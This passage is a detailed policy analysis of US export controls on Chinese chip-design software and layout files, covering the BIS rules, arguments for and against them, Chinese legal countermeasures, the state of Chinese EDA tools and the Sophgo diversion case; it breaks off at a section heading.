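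Chip-design software runs mostly on ordinary processors, which this rule does not cover. The rule would probably have little effect on a vendor that hosts design programs for Chinese customers on such machines. That could change as vendors move more simulation onto AI chips, or if Congress legislates on remote access, which the ESD Alliance lists among the subjects of bipartisan export control bills in 2026.

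### The position in December 2026

An ordinary Chinese company can again buy most American design software without a license. The vendor needs one in these cases:

- the program falls under one of the more tightly controlled entries, such as 3D006 for gate-all-around chips;
- the vendor knows that the customer will use the software to design an advanced-node chip for a Chinese factory, or the companion clauses of § 744.23 apply;
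- the customer is on the Entity List or is a Chinese military end user.

Entity List restrictions may soon cover many more companies. The list has traditionally bound only the organizations it names, so a legally separate subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. To change this, BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025. Under the rule, the restrictions on a listed organization also apply to any company in which listed organizations together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly.

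The rule was in force for about six weeks. China objected strongly to it, and its suspension became part of the Busan truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) stayed the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Just before the year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the stay to January 10, 2027. In the notice, BIS gives no reason for the short extension and says only that it will consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

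If the suspension ends, design-software vendors will have to trace the ownership of their Chinese customers, which can run through several layers of holding companies and state investment funds. The 50 percent test would cover a subsidiary that a listed company set up to buy software, but not an alias like Central South CAD Center, which has no owner to trace, or a front company whose listed backer holds no shares on paper. Customers covered by the rule may already have the programs installed, but the vendor would need an export license to renew those customers' keys.

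## The main views on controlling chips at the design stage

Most public debate over US chip controls is about finished chips and the machines that make them. Layout files and design software usually come up in passing, and arguments about lithography machines may not apply to files. Positions on the controls are also mixed. Some who want tighter rules complain that BIS can't enforce the ones it has, and some critics of broad controls would keep the narrow ones.

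### Stopping a chip before anyone can smuggle it

BIS justified the layout-file requirement by citing Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting the military, and the difficulty of telling civilian and military products apart. Acting at the design stage is also more practical because BIS has to deal with only a handful of foundries and three main software vendors. A control on finished chips has to work at every sale, since an AI processor fits in a suitcase and can change hands many times. If no foundry accepts a design, there are no chips to smuggle, and one refused tape-out can prevent a production run of tens of thousands of processors.

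The timing also works as a deterrent. A company has paid for nearly the whole design by the time it needs the license, so it may never start if it expects a refusal.

According to Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one of the Biden administration's original goals was to keep China from designing and making its own high-end chips by blocking its access to Western design tools and chipmaking equipment. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a CSIS paper, lists this goal among those Allen described. The 2022 software rules fell well short of it, since most Chinese companies could still buy ordinary American design programs.

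Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, wants to go much further. *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee, is about chipmaking equipment, which McGuire considers well suited to controls because a few American and allied companies dominate the industry and their machines are extremely hard to copy. The first reason applies to design software too. Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold roughly three-quarters of the design-software market.

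McGuire prefers country-wide controls to lists of companies. A list has to be updated for every new subsidiary, while a country-wide rule leaves far fewer ways to divert a product inside China. The layout-file requirement is already country-wide, covering every designer headquartered in China whether or not it is on the Entity List.

McGuire also wants more extraterritorial rules. When BIS extended its equipment controls to foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. McGuire would suspend those exemptions until each country matches US controls, which is how the United States built its export control coalition against Russia in 2022.

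The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party supplied some of the evidence for this in a bipartisan report in October 2025. The committee found that from 2022 to 2024, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms were restricted from supplying, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. American companies lost the sales, but the Chinese factories still got their machines. McGuire endorses all of the committee's recommendations.

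One of McGuire's proposals uses General Prohibition 10. BIS would announce that any advanced Chinese factory on the Entity List has probably obtained equipment unlawfully or will probably make chips unlawfully. A Dutch engineer would then need a US license to repair a machine at one of these factories. BIS used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips.

McGuire calls equipment the "single most decisive leverage point" and says the United States can control AI chips only as long as China can't make them. A Chinese designer that cannot use TSMC can redo its layout for SMIC, so the license requirement would achieve little if SMIC had a good enough process and enough capacity. The best reply to McGuire is that SMIC's limits make the requirement more useful for now. According to McGuire's own testimony, China still cannot make logic chips better than 7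 nanometers at scale, so access to a foreign foundry is valuable to a Chinese designer.

McGuire's point about copying is weaker for software, because a program is far easier to copy than an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which has more than 100,000 parts, takes three Boeing 747s to ship and needs regular maintenance. Design-software vendors can withhold license keys and updates, which works somewhat like withholding maintenance, but a customer with a long license or a pirated copy can keep working for a while.

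There is also little evidence yet that the extraterritorial controls on equipment work. McGuire notes that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the December 2024 rule. But that is only one quarter, and BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time, so the extraterritorial controls may not have caused the slowdown.

### Pushing Chinese firms away from American tools

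William Reinsch was under secretary of commerce for export administration under President Clinton and later spent 15 years as president of a trade association for multinational companies. Reinsch and Junusova argue that broad controls give Chinese firms a reason to drop American technology, which weakens the position the controls are meant to protect.

They call this "design-out". Chinese firms can also "design around" a control by getting a similar result in a way the control doesn't cover. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* gives the example of the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining chip that improves performance by stacking logic on top of memory.

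A Chinese designer would normally buy the best program for each step, and that program is usually American. If the designer thinks Washington may cut off its access, it has a reason to use a Chinese program for some steps, even a worse one. The Chinese vendor then has money to hire engineers, and it can find its program's mistakes by seeing it used on real designs. As the program improves, the next customer gives up less by choosing it. A CSIS paper on chipmaking equipment from the same series argues that US controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American machines, because Chinese buyers no longer trust American suppliers.

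Losing Chinese sales also leaves the American vendor with less to spend on research. Design-software companies spend more than 30 percent of their revenue on research and development, the highest share in the chip industry, according to Reinsch and Junusova. If Synopsys lost all its Chinese business, which was about 16 percent of its revenue before the 2025 cutoff, and kept spending the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would shrink by about 16 percent.

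The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) modeled this effect for the US chip industry as a whole. In its model, lower sales lead to less research, which weakens American companies and eliminates jobs in the industries that depend on them. However, ITIF assumed a full break with the Chinese market, and the present rules are much less restrictive.

*Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, from the European think tank ECIPE, adds that companies outside China may also leave American suppliers. If using an American component can put a product under US law, a European chipmaker has some reason to look for a different supplier.

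These critics accept that the controls have had some effect. The CSIS paper on designing out describes an emerging consensus that the controls held China back in the short term but that their later consequences are less certain. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and proposes combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation.

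The software cutoff of May to July 2025 is probably their best example. Reinsch and Junusova expect that using export controls as a bargaining chip will speed up China's search for replacements. They also think Beijing may ask for more next time, such as relief from the limits on ASML's lithography machines.

Defenders of the controls can answer that China was trying to replace American software anyway. Reinsch and Junusova report that in the late 1990s the Chinese government put 100 million yuan into seven design firms, including Empyrean, now the country's largest design-software company. If China was going to build its own design-software industry regardless, continued American sales would mainly have helped Chinese chip designers in the meantime.

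It is hard to measure how much the controls sped things up. Reinsch and Junusova cite a fall in the US share of chip-design revenue, from more than 50 percent in 2015 to 46 percent in 2020. Nearly all of that period came before the Huawei restrictions, and all of it before the October 2022 rules, so the fall is weak evidence of their effect.

Reinsch and Junusova's conclusion about chip design is also milder than the rest of their paper. They judge that worker shortages and poor enforcement threaten US economic security more than design-out does in this part of the industry. The paper's funders include the equipment maker Applied Materials and the ESD Alliance, the trade group for design-software companies. Both would gain from freer sales to China, so the finding that design-out is the smaller problem deserves some weight.

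The backfire argument applies better to some of the controls than to others. A blanket cutoff gives every Chinese designer a reason to move away from American software. The layout-file requirement gives designers of AI processors a reason to avoid American programs, even though it doesn't restrict software purchases. A company that uses TSMC would gain little by switching, however, because its finished chips would still be subject to US law.

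### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

Other critics share the aim but don't think these rules will achieve it. The designer works out its own chip's performance, decides whether it needs a license and applies for one. A company that plans to supply the Chinese military can skip all three steps, and nothing in a GDSII file would expose it, so the burden of the requirement falls on honest designers.

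The control on gate-all-around software has a similar weakness. According to Reinsch and Junusova, vendors told BIS they couldn't determine which programs were "specially designed" for the new transistors. The vendors then made versions of their software without the gate-all-around features. Many Chinese customers who had downloaded the earlier versions in 2022 could keep using them, but without updates or technical support.

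BIS also has limited resources for its workload. It reviewed 40,507 license applications in 2022, about 160 per working day, and Reinsch and Junusova describe its databases as outdated. They say someone can set up a shell company within days and run it for years before the authorities close it.

McGuire agrees that BIS needs more money, and argues in the testimony that Congress should pay for technical experts, better analytical tools and wider access to classified systems. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have asked for additional funds.

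A 2024 report by the Commerce Department's inspector general found a related problem with deemed exports. An exception lets companies share some sensitive technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a license. Reinsch and Junusova explain that BIS relies on the companies' internal programs to keep that technology from spreading further but does not systematically assess whether the programs work.

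Foundries now do much of the checking for BIS, but they are awkwardly placed to do it. A foundry earns money from the customers it has to investigate. It can't search an office in Shenzhen or demand bank records, and it usually doesn't see where a chip goes after delivery. It may face a penalty if it misses a front company, even though governments also find front companies hard to detect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a reasonable answer to some of these objections. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the foundry checks as a response to public requests and as help with compliance. Most export controls begin with exporters classifying their own products, and they can still work if lying is risky enough.

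The 2025 rule also addresses the most obvious lie, a Chinese designer misstating its chip's performance, because a foundry can no longer accept the designer's own figures. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the foundry checks in November 2026, it said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere.

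The rules still depend on the foundry knowing who really owns its customer. Someone like McGuire would therefore give BIS more investigators. A more pessimistic critic would say that new front companies will always appear faster than investigators can find them.

### Whose law applies to a file sent to Taiwan

The Chinese government rejects the arrangement and calls it "long-arm jurisdiction". The legal objection, which doesn't depend on sympathy for China, is that states normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. Germany, for example, does not claim authority over everything that a foreign factory makes with a German lathe. When a Shanghai company uploads a layout to TSMC, the only American connection may be a program that it used, perhaps under a license it bought years earlier.

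Europeans made much the same objection in 1982, after the Reagan administration barred foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licenses. The European Community protested that the ban violated international law, and Britain ordered several companies not to comply. A court in The Hague told the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the ban. The administration lifted the restrictions within months.

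The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it cites in its notices. The section authorizes BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. The act gives the agency broad discretion to decide which foreign-made items those are. It also exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a foreign designer would have trouble contesting the agency's view before a US judge. Because the act is a US statute, it can't settle whether the rule is compatible with international law.

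A different defense is that the United States is attaching a condition to a valuable product, American software, and a customer that dislikes the condition can buy something else. This defense is stronger for new licenses than for old ones, because a designer that bought a ten-year license in 2020 could not have known about a requirement that BIS created in 2022. It also depends on customers having alternatives, and three vendors hold most of the market.

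Supporters of the rule can point to a gap in other countries' laws. When a layout file is sent from China to Taiwan, Taiwan's export controls would normally apply to the finished chips but not to the file, because export controls govern what leaves a country. China could restrict the file but has no reason to. Taiwan could get a similar result by regulating what its foundries do for foreign customers. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compare the powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States. They examine controls on services as well as on listed goods, users and uses, and find key gaps between the American and allied systems.

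In 2022, BIS offered to replace its own rule with an equivalent multilateral control if one were agreed, which suggests that it saw the rule partly as a substitute for such an agreement.

Allied governments have objected most when the rules affected their own access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The November 2026 rule could cause a similar dispute. The Commerce Department says in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The United States would in effect be judging how well governments such as Malaysia's and Singapore's supervise companies on their own territory.

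Lawyers also worry about rules that seem to apply retroactively. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about the legal status of earlier data-center deals "contestable". Those statements concern rented computing power, but the May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips raised the same problem for layout files that had already moved within China.

### China's legal countermeasures

China has responded with laws that make it risky for companies to obey American controls. Under the commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021, a Chinese company must report to the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then order people not to comply with that law. If someone complies anyway, a Chinese company that suffers a loss as a result can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. The ministry can grant exemptions.

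If Samsung refused the Shanghai company's layout because the company had no US license, and the ministry had issued an order, the company could try to sue Samsung in China, where Samsung has factories. Samsung would then have to choose between risking a Chinese judgment and violating General Prohibition 10. TSMC's position would be less clear, because the blocking rules concern dealings with a "third country (region)" and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China.

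China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader and forbids organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies. On May 21, 2025, eight days after BIS issued its guidance on Ascend chips, the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures could be violating this law.

Neither law can get a Chinese design manufactured. A foreign foundry that has to choose will probably protect its supply of American machines, because it can't make advanced chips for anyone without them. The laws have more force against companies that earn a lot of their money in China, such as the design-software vendors.

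On October 9, 2025, China adopted the American method with new rare-earth rules that extended its licensing to certain goods made abroad. One test, which resembles the US de minimis rule, covered foreign-made products in which controlled Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. Another test, which resembles the US foreign direct product rule, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. Under these rules, a Japanese company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a German carmaker a magnet containing Chinese dysprosium. China also planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making chips of 14 nanometers or below.

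Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares China's rare-earth controls to those the United States has long used on semiconductors. Supporters of the US controls can fairly say that China no longer objects to extraterritorial rules in principle. Beijing can reply that it was retaliating, and China's export control law does provide for reciprocal measures. A Japanese magnet maker could still need permission from two foreign governments for different parts of its business.

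China suspended the rules on November 7, 2025, before the part on foreign-made goods was due to take effect that December. An alert from the law firm Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, connects this to the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. A year later both governments extended their suspensions to the same date, January 10. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Chinese extension as part of continuing talks on a lasting trade deal. According to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), it covers six notices from 2025, including the one on foreign-made goods.

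China paused several other measures for similar periods. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) concerns a ban on sending dual-use goods to those entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) concerns 11 organizations that China had barred from trading with it or making new investments there. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chipmaking and weapons.

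| Chinese measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Dual-use export ban on 16 US organizations (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from November 10, 2026 |
| Trade and investment ban on 11 US organizations (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from November 10, 2026 |
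| General ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (2024) | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (2024) | In force |

The short extensions let each government reinstate its rules in January 2027. They also support Reinsch and Junusova's view that export controls have become something to bargain with, which is a problem for anyone who defends the American rules purely on security grounds.

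### The facts in dispute

Evidence about chips won't settle every part of this argument. Someone who thinks the United States has no authority over a file sent from Shanghai to Taiwan will still think so even if the license requirement works well. Much of the remaining disagreement is about three questions of fact.

**Can Chinese firms replace American design software?** If they can do so soon for advanced chips, BIS will lose its legal basis for controlling their layout files, and American vendors will lose them as customers. If they need another decade, the controls give the United States long-lasting leverage, and the backfire argument is less urgent. The answer also affects the legal debate, because the claim that customers freely accept American conditions is more convincing if they have an alternative.

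The case for controlling chips at the design stage depends on foundries being able to recognize the designs they should refuse, even when a barred company orders under another name. The Chinese designer Sophgo's order at TSMC is the obvious test of whether they can, along with any changes foundries and BIS have made since.

McGuire expects the controls to leave Chinese chip designers further behind, while Reinsch and Junusova expect the designers to adapt and switch to Chinese suppliers. Both views could be right about different companies, because a designer of AI processors that has lost access to TSMC is in a very different position from one that designs chips for washing machines.

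## Whether Chinese firms can design advanced chips without US software

Firms in China still do most of their chip design with American software. The main exception is Huawei, which lost legal access to it in 2019. In September 2026, Huawei published a list of Chinese programs that cover a whole chip project, from planning to the final checks.

One listed American program is enough to bring a layout file under US law, so a Chinese designer gains nothing legally by replacing most of its software. It would have to replace every listed program, which makes the hardest one to replace the most important.

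### Who sells design software in China

Synopsys had 32 percent of the world market for chip-design software in 2024, Cadence 29 percent and Siemens 13 percent, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85 percent. That figure includes simulation software, testing hardware and ready-made circuit blocks, along with the sales of Ansys, which Synopsys bought in July 2025.

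The three companies are about as dominant in China. The Shanghai consultancy ICwise estimated their combined share there at 90 percent in 2021 and about 80 percent in 2023. These estimates are rough. Reinsch and Junusova, who cite them, give the share as both "nearly 70 percent" and "over 80 percent" in the same paper.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big three's share of the Chinese market | about 80% | 2023 | ICwise, cited by Reinsch and Junusova |
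| Big three's share of the Chinese market | over 80% | reported December 2025 | EE Times China, cited by TrendForce |
| Chinese vendors' share of the Chinese market | over 10% | 2024 | TrendForce |
| China's share of Synopsys's revenue | 16%, then 12% | fiscal 2024, then 2025 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| China's share of Cadence's revenue | 12–13% | company forecast for 2026 | Kundojjala and colleagues |

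China's share of Synopsys's revenue fell partly because acquiring Ansys increased the company's total revenue. But its Chinese revenue excluding Ansys also fell, by 22 percent, in the fiscal year that included the 2025 software cutoff. Management told investors that the companies it could not sell to were looking for alternatives, "typically local EDA or IP companies". Cadence's Chinese sales beat its forecast that year despite the same cutoff, so Chinese customers were not abandoning American software in general.

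Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, is small by comparison. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 566 million yuan, according to 证券时报's *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*. 吴 and 胡 (2025) forecast in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* that the Chinese market would be 22.2 billion yuan for the year. Empyrean would have about 5 percent of that market if its revenue in the second half is similar to the first.

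Empyrean spent 73 percent of that revenue on research and development and made a loss. At that rate its research budget is about $120 million a year, while Synopsys spends roughly $2.4 billion, about twenty times as much. Chinese engineers cost less, but the savings are too small to make up for that gap.

### Strong at the start of the flow, weaker at the end

Chinese vendors do best at the start of a project, when engineers test a design that exists only as text. This testing, called verification, matters commercially because it takes 60 to 70 percent of design time, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

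The leading Chinese company here is UniVista of Shanghai, which veterans of Synopsys and Cadence founded about five years ago. Huawei's list includes its simulator, UVS, and its debugger, UVD. Diao Yanqiu, chief information officer of Huawei's semiconductor business, said the list's verification programs had overtaken foreign rivals in simulation performance and capacity, according to 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026). The article reads like a UniVista announcement, but the claim is plausible because a program can simulate Verilog without confidential foundry data.

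UniVista also sells ready-made circuit blocks, where its gap with Cadence is easier to see. In June 2025 it launched a block that sends data at 32 gigabits per second per connection, and it got a test chip working with HBM3E memory. 环球网's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局* reports that several customers have successfully taped out chips with UniVista's high-speed blocks, but does not name them. Cadence's main products in 2025 included 224-gigabit connections and blocks for HBM4, the generation of memory after HBM3E.

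The middle of the design flow is harder because synthesis, placement and routing programs have to trade off speed, power and area across billions of transistors. A program that does this slightly worse makes every chip designed with it slightly larger or slower. Synopsys's Design Compiler has 84 to 85 percent of the synthesis market. Empyrean has traditionally been strongest in analog circuits, and *加快布局数字电路设计，多项产品迎来客户突破* (唐, 2025) describes it as still speeding up its move into digital design.

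At the end of the design process, sign-off programs predict whether the finished layout will work. Synopsys's PrimeTime has more than 90 percent of the market for timing analysis, and Siemens's Calibre has more than 85 percent of the market for layout checks. Empyrean sells a layout checker called Argus. Phlexing (行芯科技) sells GloryEX, which calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires, and GloryBolt, which checks that the power supply stays steady across the chip.

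These checks become much harder as transistors shrink. At 28 nanometers, engineers test a design under five to seven combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. At 3 nanometers, they test it under 20 to 30 or more, and the design must also satisfy over 25,000 design rules. A mistake that gets through on one of the newest processes costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by six to twelve months, so few designers want to be the first to rely on a new sign-off program.

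EE Times China reported in December 2025 that Chinese design tools were spreading from 28-nanometer chips toward 14-nanometer ones. According to TrendForce, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times judged the tools weakest for gate-all-around transistors.

Chinese vendors have therefore made the most progress in programs that probably matter least to the US legal claim. A layout file is clearly the direct product of the program that placed the cells and drew the wires, but it is much harder to call it the direct product of a simulator that tested an early description of the chip.

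### Huawei's tool chain

No Chinese vendor sells a proven set of programs for the whole chip-design process. Empyrean tried to fill some of its gaps by buying another Chinese vendor, Xpeedic, but the two companies could not agree on terms, according to TrendForce. Huawei instead linked programs from several vendors.

It did this for a technique called logic folding, which divides one circuit between two or more dies and stacks them. Short vertical connections replace some of the long wires, so the chip can run faster or use less power without smaller transistors. The technique suits a company that cannot use the newest manufacturing processes.

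Huawei calls the tool chain τ EDA V0.1, and Diao presented the listed programs as those for the company's first logic-folding chip. In November, Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, said the linked programs had passed a test in a real chip project, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) also describes a working tool chain tested on an actual chip.

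This is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company can design a modern chip without American software, but the engineers could also have used American programs that were not listed, such as an old copy of Calibre to check the layout. The tools are also unfinished. Phlexing and Huawei added 37 functions in 2026 and plan another 30 for 2027.

On October 15, six weeks after the list came out, Huawei's chief scientist for design software, Huang Yu, said design tools were the biggest challenge for the company's whole approach, according to 快科技's *华为半导体EDA首席科学家黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026). Huang also named advanced manufacturing and mass production as challenges.

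The chip was probably a phone processor. In July Huawei published measurements for the Kirin 2026, a logic-folding phone chip that uses 41 percent less power than its predecessor at the same performance, according to 中财网's *韬定律V2发布 先进封装EDA迎新风口* (2026). The article cites an analyst forecast that the technique will reach AI processors around 2030, probably starting with Huawei's Ascend 990.

UniVista is trying to fill the gap in physical design for such chips. On September 1 it launched 3DIC Designer, which places cells across stacked dies. UniVista says in 快科技's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) that the program can handle AI chips with a billion gates. UniVista named no customer in the announcement. The only products it says are on Huawei's list are its simulator and debugger, so Huawei has probably not yet produced a chip with the new program.

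In October 2025, Reinsch and Junusova reported that experts thought China would need at least another decade to develop leading design tools. They expected it to replace US tools only for particular steps in the short to medium term. Huawei's list came out eleven months later, which suggests the second forecast was too pessimistic, at least for a company with Huawei's resources. The first forecast is harder to judge, because a tool chain that works on one company's project can still be far behind the best.

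### Why a better program is not enough at TSMC

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require chip layouts to pass Calibre's checks, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, so a designer cannot rely only on checks of its own choosing.

Foundries insist on particular sign-off programs because a program's accuracy depends on how well it matches the foundry's manufacturing process. The foundry turns its design rules into files that the program can read, and tests them on sample layouts. For programs that predict timing or power, it also compares the predictions with measurements from real chips. Repeating this work for another vendor requires engineers from both companies, and the foundry has to share confidential details of its process. The big vendors start work with foundries on a new process design kit (PDK) about 24 months before production.

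TSMC has little reason to do this work for Empyrean. Its customers already use Calibre, and Empyrean has been on the Entity List since December 2024, which makes cooperation legally risky for a foundry that depends on American machines. Customers have little reason to buy a checker that TSMC doesn't accept, even if it is better than Calibre.

The requirement to run Calibre also helps preserve the US legal claim. A Shanghai company that drew an entire AI processor with Chinese programs would still have to run Calibre before sending the layout to TSMC. If Calibre only reported errors, the company's lawyers could argue that the file was not Calibre's direct product. But designers often also use Calibre to add filler metal, small shapes that help keep each layer flat during manufacturing, in which case an American program has drawn part of the final file.

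### Why the barrier is lower at Chinese foundries

SMIC has much more reason to work with Chinese vendors. Its customers could lose American software at short notice, and the rules already restrict that software for advanced chips that SMIC will make.

Huawei and Phlexing began developing a process design kit (PDK) together in 2024 to suit different processes and chip structures. UniVista says it built 3DIC Designer specifically for China's advanced processes.

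SMIC's slower progress also helps Chinese software vendors. TSMC introduces a new process generation every few years, and software vendors have to retune their programs for each one. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines and has to keep improving its existing processes, which gives Chinese vendors more time to find and fix mistakes in their programs.

As a result, Chinese software is advancing fastest for chips made inside China, where the US claim is already hardest to enforce. A company that wants to use TSMC's more advanced processes still has to meet TSMC's requirements.

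### Old copies and unlicensed copies

A Chinese company that can't buy American chip-design software may still have some, and how long it can legally use that software depends on the contract. Vendors used to sell permanent licenses, which let customers keep using the old version after they stopped paying for updates. Between about 2005 and 2015 the industry moved to fixed-term licenses, under which a customer that stops paying loses access. Most permanent copies are therefore probably too old to design advanced chips.

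Even a customer with years left on its license gets no updates after a cutoff, so its design software may not work with a foundry's next process design kit (PDK), the set of files needed to design chips for a particular manufacturing process. The software becomes obsolete sooner for designing chips to be made at TSMC than at SMIC.

Nobody can count unlicensed copies reliably, because companies that use them have every reason to hide it.

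Huawei shows that a large company can keep designing chips without a legal supply of American software. It lost that supply in 2019, according to 李 (2025) in *EDA：断供背景下国产替代曙光已现*. Huawei has since released several Ascend processors, which it may have designed with old copies of the American software, unlicensed copies, Chinese programs or a mixture.

A chip layout made with pirated American software is still subject to US law, so in one way pirated software is less of a problem for BIS than good Chinese software.

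### AI-assisted design

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, later told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build similar tools for the Chinese market. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) summarized the interview on October 9.

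Such a partnership would probably make Chinese designers more dependent on American software. A Chinese model might select which layouts to try, but Synopsys's programs would still synthesize the circuit and draw the wires. The layout would therefore be the direct product of those programs, even if a Chinese model directed them. Automated design also runs the programs far more often than human engineers do. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can make a project use the software three to five times as much.

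Chinese vendors are building their own versions. In September UniVista announced AI tools for verifying chips, testing their memory and designing circuit boards.

AI could also help Chinese vendors write the programs they lack. Kundojjala and colleagues doubt that any start-up can build a full set of design tools from scratch. Their example is Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, which was the largest vendor in the late 1980s and then tried to rewrite all its software at once. The project ran years late, the new software was slow and full of bugs, and Mentor fell to third place.

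That example is less discouraging now that AI can write and test much of the code. But AI cannot produce the factory measurements that make a sign-off program trustworthy. A Chinese vendor can get these measurements much more easily from SMIC than from TSMC, so faster programming would help mainly with chips made in China.

### Did the controls speed up the replacement?

Reinsch and Junusova say the controls are speeding up China's move away from American design software. Market shares only partly support this. The American vendors' share in China fell from 90 to 80 percent between 2021 and 2023, but most Chinese companies could still buy ordinary design software without a license during that period.

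Government policy was already pushing in the same direction. China aims to develop its own design tools for chips of 14 nanometers or less. In *China's domestic EDA market share doubled* (April 2024), Liang and Lin linked the growth of Chinese vendors to the country's substitution policy and to demand from 3,451 local chip designers. Fear of future controls may have influenced both the policy and the customers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

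The 2025 cutoff is a cleaner test because it affected nearly every Chinese customer at once. The Wire China reported soon afterwards that the cutoff had benefited domestic developers. If customers had rushed to Chinese software, those developers' sales should have jumped.

Revenue at two Chinese vendors of chip-design software grew modestly in the first half of 2026, rising 13 percent from a year earlier at Empyrean and 10 percent at Primarius. Both were below the 20 percent growth that 吴 and 胡 forecast for the Chinese market as a whole. Semitronix, a third vendor, grew 39 percent, but it also sells test equipment. Large customers buy design software on contracts that last several years, so part of the effect of US controls on these vendors' sales may be still to come.

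The case for acceleration is much stronger for Huawei. Before 2019, government policy alone had not made it give up American tools. After it lost access, it became a customer that Chinese vendors badly needed, willing to try unfinished programs on real chips and pay engineers to help fix them. UniVista and Phlexing can now sell the improved programs to other customers.

So far, a complete ban on one large company seems to have helped Chinese design software more than a brief cutoff of the whole country did. State support also matters, because Empyrean could not easily spend nearly three-quarters of its revenue on research without investors willing to wait for returns.

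### What would settle the question

Taking a chip apart would not settle it, because an analyst can photograph the transistors and wires but cannot tell which program drew them.

A working AI processor above the 3A090 thresholds would be convincing evidence that Chinese firms can design advanced chips without US software, if it came with a complete record of the programs used to design it. The record would have to cover synthesis, routing and sign-off, and show that the engineers did not use an American program even as a second check. Huawei is most likely to produce such a chip. It might not publish the record, although it would have a legal reason to do so if it wanted to use a foreign foundry.

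Even then, Huawei would be a poor guide to other companies, because it cannot legally buy the American programs. If a designer that can still buy from Synopsys chose Chinese programs for an entire 7-nanometer chip, that would be better evidence of the quality of Chinese software. For the layout files that BIS most wants to control, the most relevant development would be TSMC accepting a Chinese program for its final checks on an advanced process.

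## Whether the checks stop diversion to barred companies

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a chip designer in Beijing. A die of the same design later turned up inside a Huawei processor, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020. This is the most direct known test of the checks, because the designer was openly Chinese and the dies were for AI.

### From Sophgo's order to the penalty inquiry

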